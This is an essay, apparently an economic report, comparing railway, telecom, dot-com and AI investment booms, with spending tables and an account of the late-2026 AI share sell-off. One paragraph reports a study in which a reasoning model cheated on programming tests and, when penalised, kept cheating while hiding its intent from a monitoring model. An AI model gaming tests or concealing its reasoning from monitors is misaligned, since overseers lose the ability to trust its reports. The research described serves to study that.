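By 1996 the equipment maker Ciena was selling a system that sent sixteen wavelengths through a fiber at 2.5 gigabits per second each, raising the fiber's capacity from 2.5 gigabits per second to 40. By 2000 manufacturers offered eighty wavelengths at 10 gigabits per second each, or 800 in total. Odlyzko estimated that US internet backbones carried between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes in December 2000, an average of roughly 60 to 105 gigabits per second. The network still needed more than one fiber, because traffic has peaks and goes to many places at once, but companies were laying cables with dozens or hundreds of fibers in each. Every improvement in the equipment also increased the capacity of cables already in the ground, which made it harder for their owners to earn a return.

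### The surge after 1995

Andreessen left Illinois and in 1994 co-founded Netscape to sell a better browser. On 9 August 1995, before it had made an annual profit, the company offered shares to the public at $28, and they closed that day at $58.25. Venture investors could now see how quickly a stake in a young web company might pay off. Six months later President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened local telephone markets to competition and encouraged new companies to build their own networks.

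The table shows the National Venture Capital Association's totals for US venture investment, rounded to the nearest billion dollars. It also shows the year-end level of the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies.

| Year | Venture capital ($ billion) | Nasdaq at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 8 | 1,052 |
| 1996 | 11 | 1,291 |
| 1997 | 15 | 1,570 |
| 1998 | 21 | 2,193 |
| 1999 | 54 | 4,069 |
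| 2000 | 105 | 2,471 |
| 2001 | 41 | 1,950 |
| 2002 | 22 | 1,336 |

Venture investment across all industries met the definition of a surge in 1999, when it was more than three times its 1997 level. Investment in internet companies alone almost certainly surged earlier, because it started from near zero.

Telecom spending rose more steadily. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note comparing the telecom and AI booms, puts US investment in communications equipment at about $62 billion in 1996 and more than $135 billion in 2000, in constant dollars. Investment therefore grew by an average of about 21 percent a year, well below the 41 percent needed to count as a surge. Telephone companies were already spending heavily on ordinary voice networks, and this probably hides a much sharper rise in spending on fiber. On a separate measure, the industry's capital expenditure peaked near $120 billion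 in 2000, about 1.2 percent of US GDP, compared with 7.3 percent for British railways in 1847.

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the telecom boom to 1997 and attributes it to changes in technology and regulation. Multiplexing equipment and the new law arrived in the same year, so the order of events cannot show which mattered more. New York's telegraph law of 1848 raises the same problem.

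The new telecom companies borrowed much of their money, whereas the British railways had raised most of theirs from shareholders. Telecom companies' share of high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default, rose from about 15 percent in 1997 toward half in 2000. Equipment makers also lent customers the money to buy their products. Lucent committed about $8.1 billion to such loans, Nortel $3.1 billion and Cisco $2.4 billion. The equipment makers counted sales financed this way as revenue, which made demand look stronger than it was.

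The Nasdaq peaked on 10 March 2000 at 5,049, nearly five times its level at the end of 1995. By 9 October 2002 it had fallen 78 percent, to 1,114. It did not close above the old peak until April 2015.

### Web companies and their customers

A few well-informed people still had technical doubts when the boom began. The internet ran badly for about a year after the NSF handed it over to commercial providers, and an engineer whom Milgrom interviewed remembers prominent people predicting its collapse. One of them was Robert Metcalfe, who had led the development of Ethernet, a way of linking computers within a building. He promised to eat his words if the internet survived 1996, and in 1997 he blended a copy of his column with some liquid and ate it in front of an audience.

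For most web companies, though, it was unclear whether customers would spend enough to make the business profitable. Amazon's website worked, and the company sold almost $150 million of books in 1997, but nobody knew whether an online shop could charge enough to cover its warehouses, deliveries and advertising. The online grocer Webvan ordered about $1 billion of automated warehouses in 1999, within weeks of starting deliveries in its first region, around San Francisco. Its service worked, but too few people used it to cover the company's costs, and Webvan went bankrupt in July 2001.

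Companies also faced financing risk. Amazon raised about $670 million by selling bonds in February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq peaked. It was still losing money and would have found it much harder to raise that sum a year later. Some companies that failed in 2001 may have been as promising as Amazon but needed money at a worse time. It is hard to say how many, because a company that closes for lack of cash can't show whether it would have made a profit.

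### A false figure for traffic growth

Fiber companies had to estimate how much capacity the country would need. Many relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. The claim came from UUNET, the internet provider owned by the telephone company WorldCom, and a US Department of Commerce paper repeated it in April 1998. UUNET's statements in these years seem mostly to have concerned the capacity of its own network rather than traffic on the whole internet.

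In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko, who then worked at AT&T's research laboratories, found that traffic was roughly doubling each year, by which he meant any growth between 70 and 150 percent. Over three years, traffic that doubles annually grows eightfold, while traffic that doubles every hundred days grows about two-thousandfold. A company that planned for the faster rate and got the slower one would have had some 250 times as much capacity as it needed.

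The claim had been accurate in 1995 and 1996, when traffic grew about a hundredfold after the web caught on. Growth slowed in 1997, partly because manufacturers could not supply powerful enough equipment. Operators then added capacity rapidly to catch up, and people who saw this construction could easily mistake it for evidence that traffic was still growing at its earlier rate.

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error, as it would have in the railway mania. At the end of 1994, US backbones carried about 15 terabytes a month. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months for the next six years, it would have grown nearly 17 million-fold. Even spread over 500 million users, that would have meant 1.5 million bits per second per user, day and night. Most people had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day. In late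 2000 James Crowe, the head of Level 3, was still telling financial analysts that traffic doubled every three or four months, as proof that fiber supply could not meet demand.

Better figures were public throughout. *Computer Networking* (1995) reported that traffic on the NSF's backbone was growing by 100 percent a year. After 1995 most commercial providers kept their statistics private, so the evidence was less direct, but none of the other estimates came near the popular claim. The consulting firm RHK put growth at about 200 percent a year, and a study by J. P. Morgan and McKinsey, which drew partly on Odlyzko's work, put it close to 100 percent.

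In 2010 Odlyzko asked a mailing list of network engineers what they had believed at the time. According to his *summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, newcomers and people at small providers had generally taken the claim seriously, since their own traffic was often growing that fast. Veterans at large networks were sure by the late 1990s that it was false, because they could watch the data passing between networks and heard from suppliers how much equipment others were buying. Some said nothing in public out of loyalty to colleagues. Managers at the provider Genuity kept quiet because customers might conclude that the company was losing market share. Engineers could also cite the claim when they wanted a bigger budget.

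At the end of 2000, managers of AT&T's internet service asked Odlyzko to explain why his figures differed from the tenfold annual growth in internet traffic they were describing to customers. He persuaded them that traffic was roughly doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold, so its market share was doubling, yet many of them seemed disappointed. Their belief that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get money from the rest of the company.

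The engineers answered from memory a decade later, and they may have wanted to look wise. Still, their replies weaken the assumption that investors learn what specialists know, because bondholders kept lending even though many specialists knew the growth rate.

The false figure explains only part of the glut. Even at the true rate, traffic grows eightfold in three years, enough to use up a moderate excess of capacity fairly soon. But multiplexing kept adding to the excess, and rival companies built along the same routes, hoping to win the same customers. Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, quotes a consultant in Washington who watched each company lay fiber "next to what was put there last month". The city's mayor eventually paused the digging.

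### Cheap capacity after the crash

By the early 2000s companies had laid more than 80 million miles of fiber in the United States, counting each strand in a cable separately. Industry estimates suggest that most of it was unlit, meaning it carried no signals, though no exact figures exist. By some measures, prices for long-distance capacity fell by around 90 percent.

Companies that had borrowed to build networks could not pay their debts at these prices. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt, and WorldCom filed in July with $41 billion. WorldCom had also overstated its investment by recording more than $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as capital expenditure. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost 95 percent of their value.

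New owners could buy the cables for very little. One transatlantic cable cost $850 million to build and sold for $18 million, according to lecture slides from the University of Minnesota (2005). In mid-2003 the part in use could carry 192 gigabits per second, while all internet traffic across the Atlantic averaged 70. The slides attribute the telecom crash to technology meeting the demands of unrealistic business plans.

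Much of the surplus fiber stayed unused for over a decade, until video streaming and other new uses absorbed a large part of it in the early 2010s. Viewers and streaming companies benefited from cables that bankrupt firms had laid. Many of the most admired companies of 2000 did badly for their shareholders even when they survived. Cisco dominated the market for routers, but its shares fell about 89 percent and did not regain their old price until December 2025. *The Capex Cycle* finds that, of the ten largest US companies at the peak, only Microsoft beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the next twenty-five years.

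### The dates compared with the railways

For web companies, 1993 is a reasonable date for the demonstration, because the Mosaic browser showed that people without training could use the internet. The demonstration came earlier for telecom networks: MCI had coast-to-coast fiber by 1987, and the NSF's new backbone opened in 1988.

| | Demonstration | Surge | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web companies | 1993 | 1999 (venture capital in all industries, $54 billion) | 2000 ($105 billion) |
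| Telecom networks | 1987–88 | Probably none in total spending; boom from 1997 | 2000 (about $120 billion) |

The venture surge came six years after Mosaic, while the first railway surge came only two to four years after Rainhill, though the railway figure was still under £1 million. Telecoms took nine or ten years to go from working networks to a boom, closer to the fifteen years between Rainhill and the railway mania of the 1840s.

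The gap is thirty years if counted from the first ARPANET node in 1969, but doubts about the technology can explain only part of it. Before the 1980s, few people outside universities and large companies had a computer to connect. From 1988 to 1995, the network was working and growing fast, but federal rules restricted commercial traffic on its main backbone, so the low private investment in those years is poor evidence of what investors believed about the technology.

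## Artificial intelligence since 2012

Federal rules kept most commercial traffic off the main internet backbone until the 1990s, but no similar rules kept private companies out of AI. They could invest as soon as they thought it worthwhile, so the timing of their spending is better evidence of what they believed than the timing of internet investment is. It is harder to say what they were investing in, because people use "AI" both for the models now on sale and for AGI, which those models may or may not become.

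### From two graphics cards to GPT-3

A neural network is a program with many adjustable settings, called parameters. Training changes them gradually until the program's answers match a set of examples. Researchers had worked on neural networks for decades, but in 2012 most specialists in computer vision still preferred to write rules by hand for picking out edges and shapes. AI had also repeatedly disappointed investors, most recently in the expert-systems boom of the 1980s.

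In autumn 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. The correct category was missing from the network's five guesses for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry. Training the network took less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

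Informed opinion changed about as quickly as it had after the Rainhill trials. Within months, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu were bidding for the three researchers' new firm, which had no products. Google won with a bid of $44 million, according to Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers* (2021). For a company of Google's size, this was closer to a hiring budget than to an investment in buildings and equipment.

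In 2014 Google also bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. The win convinced many people that neural networks could do more than label pictures, but it did not give Google much to sell. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can improve by playing millions of games against itself, but few paid jobs are like that. DeepMind lost £470 million in 2018, but its parent company, Alphabet, took in $137 billion that year and could afford to keep funding it.

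OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, had no such parent. It created a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money for computing, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples, without separate training for those tasks. Outside estimates put the cost of its final training run at $5 million to $12 million, so eight years after the ImageNet result, a leading AI experiment still cost less than a short branch railway had in the 1840s.

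### How scaling laws turned a gamble into a budget

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a larger model would be better. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues there published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. Its loss measures how low a probability it gave to the words that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing. When the computing was split well between a larger model and more data, the curve was approximately

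L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of 11 percent. A thousand times as much reduces it by about 29 percent.

Suppose a laboratory spends $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 on three small models and measures losses of 4.00, 3.56 and 3.18. Extending the curve gives a predicted loss of about 2.83 for a $1 million model and 2.52 for a $10 million one. Before 2020, a team asking for $10 million had to argue that a bigger model would probably be better. Afterwards, it could forecast how much better, at least by this measure, from tests costing about a hundredth as much. This made it unusually easy to follow F. M. Scherer's advice to do the cheap test before the expensive building.

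The forecasts remained accurate when the investments became large. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the final loss of its GPT-4 model from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. Few investors in railways or fiber had as good a guide to how their next project would perform.

But the same report acknowledged that some of GPT-4's abilities were hard to predict. When the loss falls by 11 percent, a model might suddenly become able to do long division, or users might notice no difference. The curve also does not predict whether a model will make up facts or follow instructions, or what anyone will pay to use it. It also depends on developers finding enough good text to train on.

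The first version was partly wrong even as a guide to spending. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their model with 70 billion parameters, trained on much more text, outperformed an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that had used the same amount of computing.

Scaling laws therefore removed one part of the technical risk, the chance that more computing would stop producing better predictions, at least over the range that developers had tested. They also showed that each further 11 percent reduction in prediction error would cost ten times as much as the one before. The formula has included these diminishing returns since 2020, although skeptics often present them as a discovery that undermines the case for scaling. Whether the next improvement is worth ten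 times the money is mostly a question of market risk.

### ChatGPT, reasoning models and agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Software companies had been able to pay for similar models for some time, but OpenAI trained this one to hold a conversation and put it on a free web page. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. ChatGPT showed how many people wanted to use AI, much as the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway had shown how many wanted to travel by train.

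Microsoft promised OpenAI billions more within two months. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that by the end of 2023 Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI in return for roughly 49 percent of its future profits. Data-center sales at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, rose from $15.0 billion in the year to January 2023 to $47.5 billion in the following year.

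Investment in AI startups had started to rise earlier. Stanford University's *AI Index* put worldwide private investment in AI at $93.5 billion in 2021, more than twice the 2020 figure. GPT-3 may have encouraged some of this, but interest rates were near zero in 2021 and venture investors were putting record sums into almost every industry. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's argument that risky projects get funded when money is plentiful explains that part of the rise at least as well as proof that the technology worked. The later increase is harder to explain this way, because interest rates were much higher. US private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in 2024. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites the same index's figure of $285.9 billion for 2025.

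In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely available reasoning model. Such models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. On a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on its first attempt, while OpenAI's previous model solved 12 percent. Giving o1 more computing time for each question improved its results. Companies therefore had a second reason to build data centers, because using the models well, like training them, took a lot of computing.

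For a few days in January 2025, investors feared that cheaper models might reduce the demand for chips. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had released a reasoning model that rivaled o1, built on a base model whose final training run had cost, by DeepSeek's account, less than $6 million. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value on 27 January. The large cloud companies still spent far more in 2025 than in 2024.

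Much of the extra demand came from agents, AI systems that carry out a task through many actions, such as editing files, running programs and searching the web. In March 2025 the research group METR found that the length of software tasks the best models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Agents use much more computing than a chatbot does to answer a single question, and businesses will pay more for finished work than for advice.

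### The spending of five companies

Five American companies pay for most of the data centers. The figures for 2022 to 2025 in the table below come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which forecast a total of $755 billion for 2026. The 2026 column updates that forecast with the midpoints of the companies' October guidance, collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). For Oracle, it uses the $55.7 billion reported in The Next Web's *Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres in a single year*.

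| Capital expenditure ($ billion) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 200 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 140 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 56 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 786 |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The columns are not perfectly comparable. Oracle's fiscal years end in May, and its spending is still accelerating. Morningstar's *After Earnings, Is Oracle Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?* puts its planned spending for the year to May 2027 at $90 billion to $95 billion. Microsoft's fiscal years end in June, but its last column covers calendar 2026, so the jump shown there took place over eighteen months rather than a year. The totals also include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

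By the definition used for railways and telecoms, the surge came in 2025, when spending was two and a half times its 2023 level. Spending on AI itself almost certainly jumped earlier. The five companies' total spending fell slightly in 2023, when Nvidia's data-center sales tripled, so they must have cut other spending while they bought chips.

Spending was still rising in the autumn of 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84 percent more than a year before. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centers. Fitzgerald thinks that the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

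AI investment passed the peak of the telecom boom in 2026 as a share of GDP. Telecom investment peaked in 2000 at 1.2 percent of US GDP on one measure, and Wachter and Wachter put the peak at about 1.5 percent. British railway investment reached 7.3 percent of GDP in 1847, almost three times the AI figure for 2026. These comparisons are rough, partly because the table divides the five companies' worldwide spending by the GDP of one country. Much of the equipment is also imported. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, found that because of these imports, AI investment added less to US growth in 2025 than the headline figures suggested.

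Investment as a share of GDP also doesn't show how long the assets last. Alphabet told investors that about 65 percent of its technical spending in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The surplus fiber of 2001 was still usable a decade later, when video streaming created demand for it, but surplus AI chips would be close to worthless after that long.

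### From profits to borrowing

For the first few years the largest companies paid for their data centers out of profits, which made the boom look much safer than the telecom one. This is changing. Free cash flow is the money a company has left after running costs and capital expenditure. The four largest spenders had a combined $62 billion of it in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's was negative by $9.1 billion in the third quarter alone, and Meta's by $2.1 billion, the latter according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts "We can fund this plan", and Amazon has other profitable businesses to draw on.

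Oracle has fewer financial resources. It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion from shareholders in the year to May 2026 and planned to raise about $40 billion more in the following year. By then it had more bonds in Bloomberg's index of safer corporate debt than any other company outside finance. In the three months to August it spent $28.5 billion on plant and equipment, more than its revenue of $19.3 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). Some of its customers pay in advance for chips or supply their own, so it has to borrow less.

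Much of the demand for these data centers comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent AI developers. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would end the year with annualized revenue of more than $20 billion and had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, nearly nine times its revenue at the time. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its annualized revenue was $14 billion and that investors had just put in another $30 billion.

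OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown very fast, and both have depended on investors to pay for computing that their revenue did not yet cover. Some of those investors also sell them the computing. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on very large orders from OpenAI and Anthropic for capacity that uses Amazon's own chips. Lucent and Nortel also financed their customers in the 1990s, though with loans. A shareholder cannot force a struggling company into bankruptcy as a lender can, but in both cases the seller's revenue depends more on its own financing than it appears to.

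By the end of September 2026, Alphabet had also promised $924 billion in future purchases. These promises resemble calls on railway shares because much of the spending in 2027 will follow from decisions managers made in 2025 and 2026. Unlike railway shareholders, who could not cancel their calls, chip buyers can still cancel some of their orders.

### Which technical risks remained

By the start of 2025, informed people agreed that language models could write fluent text, answer a wide range of questions and help programmers, all at a price many customers would pay. Scaling laws had shown that more computing power improved models' predictions, and reasoning models had shown that it could also improve their problem-solving. By any ordinary standard, developers had eliminated the technical risk of building a useful AI model before investment surged.

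Reliability becomes more important as models take on longer work. If an agent gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, it will complete a ten-step task about 90 percent of the time and a hundred-step task only 37 percent of the time. Real agents do better than this because they can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but METR found the same general pattern in 2025. The tasks that models could complete 80 percent of the time were about a fifth as long as those they could complete half the time. Models can now complete much longer tasks, but a company that has to check every result still saves less money than one that can trust the agent, and will presumably pay less for the agent.

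Companies also need to know what an agent will do when nobody is checking. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without doing the work. A second model that read its written reasoning caught most of the cheating. When the researchers penalized the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it kept cheating but often stopped writing the intention down. In December 2026, methods for aligning and monitoring models are still imperfect, while companies are giving agents access to more of their systems.

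These defects are tolerable in a chatbot that drafts letters, but they help determine whether the technology works at all in the larger business that would justify a trillion dollars a year, where agents do much of an office's work with little supervision. This illustrates the doubt among the workshop practitioners that anyone could cleanly separate technical risk from market risk.

### Will revenue cover the build-out?

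Optimists can point to paying customers. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that in the third quarter of 2026 Google's cloud revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, and revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew by 48 percent. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40 percent in each of the next two years. The revenue figures for Google and Microsoft are much better evidence than the claim that internet traffic doubled every hundred days, because they record actual payments and come from the companies' published accounts.

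Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. They write that in past booms that ended in busts, companies built ahead of paying customers, and that AI companies so far have not. But as in those booms, investors can buy pure-play shares and companies are using outside money.

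The outlook is less comforting. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue would have to grow by 64 percent a year, or about 2.7-fold in total, to cover the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years. If it grew by 40 percent a year, it would reach only 73 percent of the required level. Their figure also measures what data center owners receive. Part of that revenue comes from AI laboratories spending investors' money, so it could shrink if investors lost patience, even if ordinary customers kept buying.

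Carpinelli and colleagues reached a similarly hopeful conclusion in January 2026. They calculated that, at current prices and rates of use, new data centers would pay for themselves quickly and their services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment did. That conclusion depends on prices holding up while a great deal of new capacity opens, and prices collapsed in the telecom boom.

The economist Servaas Storm (2025) thinks the money is already lost. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* gives four reasons why the boom must end in a crash. First, customers will not pay enough for AI services to recover more than $5 trillion of planned investment, especially as Chinese competitors push prices down. Second, companies will have to borrow heavily against chips that may be obsolete in two or three years. Third, shortages of workers, electrical equipment and grid connections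 will prevent them from building the data centers on time. Fourth, scaling will not produce AGI, because language models complete patterns without having a sound model of the world.

A year later, Storm has proved right that companies would borrow more and that construction would be slow, and he even listed "regulatory blowback" among the obstacles to construction. He has been wrong about revenue so far, though most of the $5 trillion has yet to be spent.

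Profits depend heavily on whether he is right about obsolete chips. Servers bought for $60 billion cost $10 billion a year if they last six years. If they last only three, they cost $20 billion a year, and a margin like the 43 percent in Warren and Gildea's estimate would disappear. The best evidence against him comes from Oracle. In the three months to August 2026, it renewed or resold every expiring contract for its AI chips at a price 20 percent higher than before, and most of those chips were at least four years old, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of the company's call with analysts. This shows that old chips can keep their value during a shortage, but Oracle has not had to find customers for them in a glut.

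Storm's technical argument has held up worst. He argued that leading models cannot reason, citing a paper by Apple researchers in which they failed a puzzle about moving disks between pegs even when they had the method for solving it. Five months before he wrote, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have improved greatly since. His economic case does not depend on this argument, because the railways of the 1840s and the fiber networks of the 1990s worked well and most of their investors still lost money.

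Wang and Chen fall between these camps, calling AI "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They think that the large chip and cloud companies earn enough to justify much of their value, and that the danger is mainly in highly priced private laboratories, speculative data-center projects and software firms with thin profits. This distinction is sensible but incomplete, because sales at large companies such as Nvidia and Oracle depend partly on whether private laboratories can keep raising money.

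### The sell-off of late 2026

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the last months of 2026. The first shock came on 29 October, when Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 percent, their worst day ever, after the company reported record capital expenditure and slower growth in its search business. Amazon's shares dropped by about 7 percent that evening after it reported its own results.

On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the fall spread to the whole market. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq entered a correction, meaning a fall of at least 10 percent from a recent high. Nvidia's shares fell 9 percent during the day, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12 percent. The Nasdaq 100 slid again on 25 November, losing more than 4 percent, according to *US stocks sell-off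 deepens as AI trade cracks* (The Irish Times, 2026). Nvidia fell another 7 percent on 4 December.

Most accounts of the 5 November selloff began with the election. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, noted that voters had just overwhelmingly rejected data centers. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), a Reuters report, also cited worries about financing, construction delays and the returns on AI spending. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the data-center capacity they expected the United States to add in 2028. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record. By December, coverage had shifted its focus to revenue. EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) attributed the drop to doubts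 about whether AI sales could pay for the infrastructure.

Explanations of a single day's prices are partly guesswork, since nobody can ask all the sellers why they sold, but none of these reports attributed the selling to a loss of faith in the models. They cited market risk, financing risk and a political obstacle to building. The election had the opposite effect to New York's telegraph law of 1848, which had encouraged investment.

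So far the fall is small compared with the Nasdaq's 78 percent loss after March 2000, and it does not mean spending has peaked. British railway shares peaked in August 1845, two years before railway investment did. In October 2026 Amazon and Alphabet still planned to spend considerably more in 2027.

### Today's models or AGI

The best date for the demonstration of the AI models now on sale is November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Some specialists chose GPT-3 in 2020, but ChatGPT persuaded executives who had ignored GPT-3 to change their plans within weeks. AGI has no demonstration date yet, because informed people still disagree about whether today's methods can produce it.

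| | Demonstration | Surge | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's models | 2022 | 2025 ($381 billion) | None yet |
| AGI | None yet | 2025 (the same $381 billion) | None yet |

If investors were paying for today's models, AI fits fairly well with the claim that large investment follows a demonstration. The surge in investment came three years after the demonstration, or about one year if we count from the jump in Nvidia's sales. If investors were paying for AGI, AI is a counterexample, and a far larger one than the atmospheric railway, because they have put hundreds of billions of dollars into construction before anyone has shown that AGI can be built.

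A few investments clearly belong to the second kind. In April 2025 Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion without a product or any revenue. The cloud companies mostly give more ordinary reasons for their spending, such as signed contracts and customers waiting for capacity. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence when they present their results, and found no mentions at Amazon or Alphabet in October 2026. This is weak evidence of what the executives privately hope for, because shareholders worried about cash would rather hear about customers.

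AI companies can use the same data center to serve chatbot users today and train a more capable model next year. The directors of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway were in a similar position, because they could have fallen back on a slower railway if the locomotive had failed. Whether the owners of AI data centers have as good a fallback depends on how much of their capacity customers of today's models would use, and how much they would pay for it.

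## Cases where the money came before the technology worked

If today's data centers are a bet on AGI, investors are again funding a technology before it works. In the 1980s they paid for programs meant to do the work of experts, in the 2000s for new kinds of solar panel and biofuel, and in the 2010s for self-driving cars. Today they are also paying for fusion power and quantum computers. In several of these cases investors believed they already had proof that the technology worked, which weakens what otherwise looks like the best evidence against the claim that large investment waits for proof.

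### Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation

An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of rules of the form "if this is true, do that". Researchers at Stanford University built an early one, MYCIN, in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics. In a trial published in 1979, judges who did not know who had written each prescription approved 65 percent of MYCIN's, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the five Stanford specialists. From 1980 another system, XCON, checked customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out which parts each computer needed. By 1986 the company estimated that XCON was saving it $40 million a year.

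These results showed that rules could do a narrow job well, but not what it would cost to write and maintain rules for other jobs. Digital had to change about half of XCON's rules every year to keep up with its own products, and few buyers had engineers who could do the same.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* estimates that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) attributes the bust at the end of the decade, when hundreds of AI firms went bankrupt, mainly to expert systems that were too expensive to apply and did not make a profit.

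In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason from facts and rules, understand speech and translate between languages. Small programs could already reason this way, but nobody had shown that the method could handle ordinary language, or that hundreds of processors could share the work efficiently. The ministry spent about 54 billion yen, or some $400 million. Its researchers built machines with hundreds of processors, but they got nowhere near the goals for language. Meanwhile, ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that there was little demand for specialized ones, and in 1992 the ministry gave the software away.

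The project also frightened other governments into spending. The Pentagon's research agency, which had paid for the ARPANET, spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative over the following decade, and Britain announced a £350 million program.

### Clean technology, 2006 to 2011

Venture investors put $1.75 billion into clean energy companies in 2006, several times as much as in earlier years, and more than $5 billion in 2008. *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O’Sullivan, 2016) calculates that investors put in over $25 billion between 2006 and 2011 and lost more than half of it. The rise and fall in funding affected new companies most. Clean Energy Trust's *Silicon Valley cleantech don’t mix* reports that 16 companies raised a first round in 2006 and more than 100 in 2008, but barely 25 a year after that.

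The Federal Reserve's main interest rate stood at 5.25 percent for more than a year from June 2006, so cheap money cannot explain how this boom began. Investors were optimistic because oil and gas prices were rising, governments were subsidizing clean power, and the solar company First Solar had gone public at a value of more than a billion dollars. In 2007 the venture investor John Doerr called green technology "bigger than the Internet".

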